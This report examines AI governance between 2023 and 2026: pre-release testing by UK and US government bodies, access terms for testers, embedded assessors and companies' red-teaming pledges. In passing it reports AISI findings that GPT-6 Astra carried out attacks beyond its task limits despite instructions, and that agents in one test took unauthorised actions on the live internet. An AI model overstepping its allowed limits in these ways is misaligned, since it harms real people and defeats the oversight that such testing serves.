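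On 2 June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

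In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology went through the blueprint provision by provision. She accepted that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. But she called the deadline a rule "whose failure mode is automatic permission", because it would weaken the test when CAISI was busiest. She suggested a time-limited extension instead. Anthropic's proposal, which came eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

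The veto affects release, but whether review happens before training depends on what triggers the review, and OpenAI again chose release as the trigger. It also proposed periodic assessments by organisations certified by CAISI, covering security, highly capable models in internal use, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. These would cover the internal models that the July pledge's testing duties leave out. Developers would also give CAISI some of their measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement, which partly revives the 2023 idea of government insight. An assessment might fall just before a large training run, but OpenAI did not propose requiring developers to wait for an assessment before training.

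### Safety cases reviewed by the company's own leaders

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also wrote that it intended to "involve external organizations" as its new approach developed.

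On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It described full safety cases as an ideal OpenAI was working towards. The proposal went further than OpenAI had before by calling for a written argument about training itself.

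Bu (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

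This is a serious check, in one respect stronger than anything GPT-4's testers had, because a single person can stop the work. But everyone with a veto is an OpenAI executive. Bu adds that "auditors" must have enough access to verify the case, but doesn't specify whether they come from outside the company.

The timing also falls short of the 2023 idea. According to Bu, the documentation is due before a run starts or continues, while OpenAI's opening sentence mentions only continuing. Either way, reinforcement learning normally comes after pre-training, so a model already exists by the time anyone writes the safety case. The guidelines also do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) noted.

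### Outsiders inside the company

On 12 September, sixteen days before that post, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that a developer should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

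OpenAI launched the programme on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. METR, the former ARC team, would study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire would analyse models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), and Transluce would look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo would investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

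The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable, and Apollo could explain how the cuts affected its conclusions. Apollo could publish what its staff learned in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently.

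Critics compared this with what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's phrase about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and thought its partners were good, but did not think it met the September pledge.

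He was right on both counts. The assessors would see far more of a model's development than GPT-4's testers had, some of it during training. But their agreed tasks concern models and runs that already exist. If they stayed for years, their findings on one run could inform the plan for the next, which would come close to review before training, but Apollo's four months are too short for that.

Two days after OpenAI named the assessors, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The document named only an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as bodies that may review or oversee these judgements.

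### Limits before building

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the proposal would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. This was the closest OpenAI had come to the timing suggested in its February 2023 remark. The published accounts of the proposal do not name an independent body to judge the safeguards, and InfoCom reported that OpenAI had left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

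OpenAI wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That would suit review before training, because perplexity is calculated directly from the quantity OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4 using much smaller models. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still become much more capable. OpenAI had published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders could not verify them.

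## What model access did the UK government ask for in 2023, and what did it get?

In June 2023 the British prime minister announced that three AI companies had agreed to give his government access to their models. The public terms were one sentence in a speech. By early 2024, government testers had access to at least one unreleased model, and in November 2024 they published their first joint report with the US government on testing a model before its release. By 2026 they were testing some of the world's most powerful models with safeguards switched off. But access was still voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without giving them access first.

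### "Early or priority access"

On 12 June 2023, the month before the White House pledge, then prime minister Rishi Sunak said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He wanted the access to help researchers build better evaluations and help the government understand the opportunities and risks of these systems. No written version of the commitment appears to be public.

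"Early" suggests that the government would see a model before the public, although Sunak didn't say what the access would be earlier than. "Priority" doesn't suggest this, because a company can give a customer priority for a product already on sale, for instance by letting it send more requests than others can. Because Sunak said "or", a company that offered only priority access would have kept its word. He also didn't specify new models or all models, so access to GPT-4, released three months earlier, would have counted.

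"Access" is vaguer still, because a tester's access to a model can take several forms, from shallow to deep:

- the tester sends prompts and reads the replies, while the company runs the model on its own computers;
- the tester can also fine-tune the model, or use it with some safeguards removed;
- the tester can examine the model's internals, meaning the calculations it carries out as it produces an answer;
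- the tester holds a copy of the weights, and can run, study and retrain the model without the company.

Journalists noticed the vagueness within days. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted that the promise did not necessarily give the UK complete access to the models or their code. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was unclear what the companies would share, and warned that, without a legal framework, they could influence how the government approached the safety of their technology. But the news service MLex reported that the companies would share "early versions of new AI models" (Hersey, 2023), a firmer promise than the one Sunak had announced.

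In the same week, the research organisation GovAI published *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which noted that nobody had yet put the pledge into operation and questioned whether early access alone would tell the government enough. The concern is fair, because a tester given a finished model learns little about the larger one the company is planning.

### Negotiating how deep the access would go

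A new government taskforce with £100 million to spend was responsible for using the access. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, his department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published a progress report arguing that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise risk "marking their own homework".

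One of the taskforce's first partners was ARC Evals, the team that had tested GPT-4. The taskforce cited the team's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on whether their systems could replicate themselves, and planned to work with it on risks "just beyond the frontier". Paul Christiano, who had co-founded ARC and once led a research team at OpenAI, joined the taskforce's advisory board. These ties don't establish that GPT-4's testing prompted the June request for access.

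In the same report, the taskforce wrote that the three companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", and attributed this to the prime minister's announcement, though Sunak had not said "deep". The taskforce was also preparing computers for fine-tuning and interpretability research, which require more access than a chat interface provides.

Three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the two sides were still negotiating. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023), which summarised the report, said officials wanted to examine the models' internal operations. The developers worried about revealing proprietary information and attracting cyberattacks, and no law required them to share anything.

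Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* reported that the talks also covered weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said that handing them over would have "significant security implications", and that the company was instead looking at providing the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's computers. A person close to the talks told the Financial Times that the companies weren't being obstructive and that there was "no button" they could press to make it happen.

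Anthropic's objection was reasonable. A stolen copy of the weights can't be recalled, and each additional copy gives thieves another target. All three companies had also joined the White House pledge in July to protect unreleased weights, Google DeepMind through its parent, Google. But with API access, the company controls what testers can do, including whether they can fine-tune the model. ARC had tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning it, and the taskforce could have ended up in the same position.

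### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day he announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said the two sides would jointly test the safety of new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had.

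The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. It is a chair's statement, the host's record of a meeting, and has no signatories. It lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, along with ten company names, including all seven companies that had made the White House pledge in July, plus Mistral AI and xAI. China, which had signed the summit's general declaration the day before, isn't listed.

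The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing, and "acknowledged" that the risks of new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. No company agreed to hand over a model, and the statement sets no date, level of access or length of test. Even so, Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that the companies had "signed on" to an agreement, while calling it non-binding.

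The Frontier AI Taskforce had used nearly the same sentence about assessing risks in its second progress report, in October, where it wanted models "rigorously and independently assessed". The Bletchley statement omits "independently". No public record appears to show who removed the word or whether the change was deliberate, and other passages of the statement do mention external evaluation.

The statement gives governments a growing role in making sure that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. Under that wording, the UK had a clear claim to test models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, while the United States had the first claim to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments also planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely.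 Receiving results is much less useful than having access to the model, because a country with only the results can't run its own tests.

In a press release, the UK government claimed a move away from leaving responsibility for judging safety "solely with the companies". The statement supports that claim as a description of what governments intended, but it didn't give them a way to act on it.

Sunak also told the summit that until then "the only people testing the safety of new AI models" had been the companies developing them, although ARC had tested GPT-4 before its release and his own taskforce had publicly described that work eight weeks earlier. The promise at Bletchley that states would do the testing was new. The UK turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and told it to be ready to assess the models due for release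 in 2024.

### Did the companies deliver in 2024?

AISI soon had access to at least one unreleased model. In an update dated 5 February 2024, AISI reported that since October it had begun pre-deployment testing. It didn't name the models, but a news item, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, cited a Financial Times report that they included Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the item, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted AISI to tell them how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a danger. No policy prevented a company from releasing a model that AISI had found risky.

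Those were sensible questions, but the Bletchley statement answered neither. A company with a launch date needs to know whether a test will take a week or two months. Without a rule for what happens after a bad result, the company can't tell whether it is getting advice or applying for permission to launch.

Later in 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies had not given AISI access to their models before deployment. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and said that only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

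Whether the companies broke a promise depends on which version of it one uses. Sunak said at Bletchley that new models would undergo joint testing before release, and Claude 3 clearly did not meet that standard. Anthropic did not break the published statement, in which it agreed only that such testing was important. Under the June wording, it could have met its commitment by giving AISI priority access to Claude 3 on the day of its release.

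The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, wrote in *Safety first?* that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI pre-release access before the summit. That list includes Microsoft, which Sunak had not mentioned in June, and leaves out Meta, which Politico counted among the companies that had failed to deliver. The most likely explanation for these differences is that the parties never wrote the terms down in one place, or never published them.

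That makes it hard to show that any company broke its word. But the companies still bear some responsibility, because they let a prime minister announce an agreement in their presence and do not appear to have corrected him. Clark's reply fits this reading. He called pre-deployment testing difficult, whereas someone who thought he had never agreed to it would probably have said so.

AISI's first published results did not resolve the dispute. *Our fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, announced tests of models already available to the public. Anyone with an account could have tested them, although few could have matched the institute's expertise.

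### The first published pre-deployment tests

AISI and its American counterpart published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation on 19 November 2024, seventeen months after Sunak's June speech. It covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their second, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December. So by the end of 2024, two of the companies that Politico had named earlier that year had given the institute a model before release.

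The British and American governments had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, the partnership helped with the difficulty the Bletchley wording had left, but it also meant that British access to American models could come to depend on relations with Washington.

Government testers later got deeper access. The British law firm Burges Salmon, describing work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025, wrote that the companies had given government testers models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company's work with the British and American institutes, which included joint red teaming of its protections against biological misuse, led to stronger safeguards in its products. This is a company's account of its own partnership,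 but it is plausible because a tester who knows how a filter works can look for its weak points directly instead of guessing.

Progress was uneven, even at Google DeepMind, which had the best early record. Time magazine reported in August 2025 that the company had not given AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment, although the company said it had shared the model with the institute. That month, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating commitments it had made at a 2024 summit. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, they complained that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. That complaint was about publication rather than access. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, noted that no rules required developers to share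 models for evaluation.

### Access in 2026

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

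According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), OpenAI gave AISI its GPT-6 Astra model before the public release, and the institute tested it with the cyber classifiers (filters that block help with cyberattacks) switched off. The tests took place in a simulation, so the model couldn't reach live systems. AISI found that Astra carried out attacks outside the limits of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and published this finding on 28 September, after the release.

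GPT-4's testers could see that model with few safeguards only by using an early version. When some safeguards are filters separate from the model, a company can turn them off and let testers see what a nearly finished model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI tested Astra's successor under similar conditions, without the public version's protections against cyberattacks. OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version of that model too, according to the Turkish broadcaster's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

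Testing a model without its safeguards doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Earlier in 2026, AISI checked the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found weaknesses that OpenAI then addressed. But a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Outside testers hadn't checked OpenAI's last round of changes to GPT-4 either, so this gap remained after three years of progress on access.

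Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it, although it had let American bodies do so. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. If Politico's 2024 report was right, it was at least the second, after Claude 3. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and still let AISI test it.

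Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies". ITPro had no confirmation from either company. In 2023 and 2024, the companies decided whether Britain saw their models. If the report is accurate, by late 2026 a foreign government was also asking them to hold models back.

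British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list every model under evaluation. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him on weeks of talks with the US government and the laboratories to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

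### ARC and AISI compared

| Feature | ARC's access to GPT-4 | AISI's access by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Several early versions, not the final model | Pre-release versions of many leading models, but not all |
| Depth | Prompts inside ARC's own program; no fine-tuning | Some models with cyber safeguards off; some documentation and non-public tools |
| Time | Not stated in OpenAI's system card | No published minimum |
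| Publication | OpenAI's system card and ARC's own update | AISI's own reports, in several cases after release |
| Influence on release | None guaranteed; OpenAI decided | None guaranteed; the developer decides |

AISI improved on ARC's access mainly in depth and in the number of developers covered. Little is public about how long either had to test, but a permanent institute can do much of its work before the model arrives. AISI spent five months building the simulated company network on which it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas ARC had to develop its methods while it tested GPT-4. AISI ran its test twelve times, and the median run took about 15 hours, so all twelve would take roughly a week in sequence and much less in parallel.

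Because AISI is permanent, it can also compare models from different developers and track results over time. ARC's finding that GPT-4 could not copy itself was a single result about one developer's model. AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, and at the end of 2025 it combined two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has run the same cyber tests on models from different companies, which no developer could do with its rivals' unreleased models. It has also studied self-replication, as ARC did, and in 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for abilities a model would need to replicate itself.

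AISI is also more independent than OpenAI's hand-picked testers were, because taxpayers fund it. Its findings can reach people with more power than a company's safety team. AISI shared its GPT-6.2 Astra results with Andy Burnham, the prime minister, before he spoke publicly about AI risk on 30 November 2026. The taskforce's first advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the government could draw on knowledge of real attackers that a small non-profit would struggle to get.

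State testers can make serious mistakes too. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that in July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

AISI needs the companies' goodwill to see their next models, which also weakens its independence. This gives it a reason to soften criticism or delay it until after a launch. There is no evidence that AISI has done so, and its reports on Astra were unflattering to OpenAI. But the incentive would be much weaker if the law required developers to provide access.

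The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed such a law in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Institute wanted a regulator with powers to compel access for testing and set conditions for public release. It praised AISI's technical ability but found that AISI was disconnected from regulatory action, so identifying a danger did not lead to preventing it.

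The government has said it might legislate if voluntary arrangements stop working, but for now it still relies on requests to companies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December 2026, records that Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wanted international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.

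A British law compelling access would have limits, because the strongest models come mostly from American companies, which could respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. In that case, British hospitals and government departments would still face attacks from people using the same models elsewhere, and AISI would have lost its chance to study those models in advance. So a power to compel access would be most useful if the United States accepted it, or at least did not ask its companies to refuse.

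## Have the companies kept the red-teaming pledge?

As far as outsiders can tell, the companies have kept the pledge only in part. According to the most thorough study so far, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the sixteen signatories whose published documents showed, by the end of 2024, that they met the whole red-teaming clause. Half of the signatories had shown that outsiders red-teamed their models, and some of that evidence is weak. No signatory appears to have publicly withdrawn from the pledge, but nobody enforces it, and the administration that obtained it left office in January 2025.

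### How the main study worked

Wang and colleagues posted their study on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the pledge's wording, and scored sixteen companies on every one, making 480 judgements in all. A company earned a point for each indicator that its published documents showed it had met.

The researchers used only what the companies had published, such as technical reports, blog posts and policies. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company could control its score by deciding what to disclose. They searched by hand, used the AI search service Perplexity to find further documents, and stopped at 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the one they considered the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI.

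Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and all four discussed the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers say the pledge's ambiguous wording caused much of the disagreement.

The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged less than 45%.

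The published versions of Wang and colleagues' paper give different scores for some of the leading companies. In the text of the revised preprint, Anthropic and Microsoft both score 83.3% and Google 80.0%. In the conference proceedings, Anthropic scores 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. The lower figures are probably right, because the preprint's own scores for each commitment add up to them.

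The overall score is a poor guide to red teaming. Four of the 30 points are for marking AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose flagship models produce neither received all four automatically. Four of Cohere's 13 points came this way.

### The scores on red teaming

For the red-teaming clause, the study used three indicators, worth a point each:

- **Internal red teaming:** the company distinguishes this work from external testing, and it covers at least misuse, risks to society and national security.
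- **External red teaming:** the company describes a structured exercise devoted to outside testing, including what the outsiders did. Paying strangers to report bugs doesn't count.
- **Coverage:** the company's red teaming covers every risk area named in the clause.

In the table, "yes" means that a company had published enough to earn the point.

| Company | Signed | Internal | External | Coverage | Red-teaming score | Overall score |
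|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 77% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 67% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 50% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | No | No | 33% | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | No | No | 33% | 67% |
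| Cohere | September 2023 | No | Yes | No | 33% | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | Yes | No | 33% | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | Yes | No | 33% | 37% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 53% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 50% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 37% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 37% |
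| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | No | 0% | 13% |

The average red-teaming score was 35%, or 17 of a possible 48 points. The seven July signatories earned twelve of those 17.

Google, for example, scored two points out of three, or 67%. It earned the internal point because it has a company-wide red team that tries different kinds of attack, and its technical report on the Gemini models describes internal testing for security, safety and privacy failures. It earned the external point for taking part in the DEF CON event of August 2023 and working with a few independent groups on what the study calls unstructured red teaming. It lost the coverage point because the Gemini report discusses weapons and harms to society but not the effects of tool use or of interaction between systems.

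A stricter scorer might also have withheld the point for external red-teaming. The rubric calls for a structured exercise, and the independent groups' work was unstructured, so the point depends largely on DEF CON.

Four companies, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, earned the external point solely for taking part in DEF CON. All four signed the pledge in September 2023, the month after the event, so the study counts testing done before they signed as keeping the pledge.

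Four companies reported using outsiders but did not receive the point for external red teaming. Inflection had commissioned outside experts, IBM had hired another firm, Salesforce had run two external exercises, and Apple had included external participants in its red teaming. Wang and colleagues withheld the point because none of the four gave enough detail to show that its regime was "detailed", the word used in the pledge. The study credited eight companies with external red teaming. That number would fall to four if it excluded companies whose only evidence was DEF CON, and rise to at least twelve if it counted every company that reported using outsiders.

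Of the three indicators, companies scored lowest on coverage, where only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. Meta and Microsoft showed no evidence of red teaming for self-replication. Nvidia's published account did not adequately cover weapons or cyber capabilities. A company could lose this point by missing a single area, so the companies marked "no" include both near misses and those that disclosed almost nothing.

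The public often can't see what the testers found, even when a company earned points for testing. The study scored separately, under commitment 6, whether companies published adversarial test results, and at least nine of the sixteen failed. Google failed because it listed three types of external testing for Gemini without giving the results. OpenAI had published examples of its testers' findings on GPT-4 before any pledge existed.

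### What a low or high score can hide

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that a company did no testing. IBM scored zero for red teaming but earned a point for publishing red-teaming results, so it clearly did some. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof, since only commitment 6 required public reports on models.

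Excluding press reports also produced an odd result for government testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, because both had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google did not earn it, although according to press reports it had let the UK's institute test models before release.

Some of the low scores may not reflect broken promises. The researchers assessed Microsoft on Phi-4, a model designed to be small and therefore probably outside the scope of the July pledge. Palantir scored zero, although the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models.

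High scores have the opposite weakness, because yes-or-no indicators can't measure quality. A company can earn the external point regardless of how many outsiders took part, how long they had, what access they received, whether they finished before the release or whether the company acted on what they found.

The researchers acknowledge this limit. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies publish a progress report six months after signing.

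Eight signatories have published accounts of how they meet the commitments. Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with these accounts. Salesforce, for example, said it rewarded outsiders who find flaws, but its bug bounty programme did not explicitly cover the company's AI systems. The researchers were more impressed by Anthropic, which had published a page listing the actions it had taken on each commitment.

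In July 2024, for the pledge's first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had met each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, reporting by third parties and public reports.

The two assessments largely agree, but both relied mainly on information from the companies. Heikkilä used the companies' replies, along with comments from outside researchers, and Wang's team used the companies' published documents. A company that exaggerated its testing could therefore have misled both.

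### Would the companies have tested anyway?

When the companies signed, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that they "may already be following" most of the guidelines. The scores are consistent with this. The July signatories had had more time, but Wang's team thought their higher scores were more likely due to existing business practices that were closer to the commitments.

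OpenAI is the best test case because it published system cards for major models before and after signing the pledge. It tested GPT-4 before the pledge existed. When it published GPT-4o's card in August 2024, it said that doing so was consistent with its voluntary commitments to the White House.

| | GPT-4, before the pledge | GPT-4o, after the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | More than 50 | More than 100 |
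| Versions they saw | Earlier versions only | Several versions, including candidates for the final model |
| Outside test of autonomous abilities | ARC, before release | METR, after the text version's release |
| Result that would stop a release | None stated | A risk score above "medium" after safeguards, as judged by OpenAI |
| System card | Published with the model | Published about three months after the text version's release |

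OpenAI recruited about twice as many testers for GPT-4o as for GPT-4 and let some of them see later versions, but it was slower to publish the system card. The public could use the text version from May 2024, while red teaming continued into late June and the card appeared in August. Some of the later work concerned voice features, which OpenAI released separately, but that explains only part of the three-month delay.

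OpenAI therefore used outside testers before and after making the pledge, so the pledge can't be the reason it started. The pledge may have influenced the changes, since the release threshold came from a framework that OpenAI had linked to it. But OpenAI's models and safety staff changed a good deal between 2023 and 2024, and two system cards aren't enough to separate the pledge's effect from other causes.

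There is little public evidence that the pledge changed the companies it could have changed most, those with less of a record of outside testing. Among the July signatories, these were Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Amazon and Inflection did not earn the external point. Meta did, partly for DEF CON, but it had already used outside contractors and vendors to red-team Llama 2, which it released three days before the White House announcement.

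Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state what they changed because of a commitment. That would help, though a company's account of what it would have done otherwise is hard to check.

### Late and missing reports in 2025 and 2026

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and tests) about three weeks later. Google had told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already red-teamed the model, and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. That August, 60 British lawmakers complained about the gap in safety information.

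Google's defence is weak if we judge it by the pledge's purpose. Commitment 6 promises a report on each significant public release, with no exception for experimental releases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable publicly available models that spring. But the commitment sets no deadline, so Google could claim to have kept it by publishing late.

OpenAI published no system card at all for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and it gave a different reason. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card. Whether that reason is adequate depends on how one reads the July scope rule, which is ambiguous. If the threshold stays at the level of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was covered, because it was more capable than GPT-4. If the threshold rises with the industry, GPT-4.1 was probably exempt, because OpenAI had already released stronger reasoning models.

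The clause doesn't settle the two clearest disputes of 2026 either. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's testing, it could argue that American bodies had served as its independent experts, because the clause doesn't specify which experts a company must use. OpenAI didn't break the clause when AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, because the companies never promised to show outsiders the final version.

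These cases show that a company can publish a report late, or not at all, without clearly breaking the pledge. They are not a fair sample of the companies' conduct, though, because a report that appears on time rarely makes the news.

### Does the pledge still hold?

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", even if the Biden administration ended first. They set no penalty for dropping the commitments sooner and no procedure for withdrawing.

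Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 did not cancel the pledge, because the commitments were the companies' own promises. Wang and colleagues confirm that the commitments "were not undone". All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* says several AI companies affirmed after the November 2024 election that their commitments were unchanged. The article is unsigned and doesn't name the companies, so it is weak evidence for any particular one.

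The change of government did remove the main source of pressure on the companies. When the Biden White House announced the pledge, it said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it set up no other means of following up. The next administration had not obtained the promises and had little political reason to remind the companies of them.

Anthropic then appeared to back away from several of its 2023 commitments, removing them from the safety section of its website early in 2025, according to a finding by the watchdog group The Midas Project reported in OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. These included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic left up its later promises about AI-generated sexual imagery and did not announce the change.

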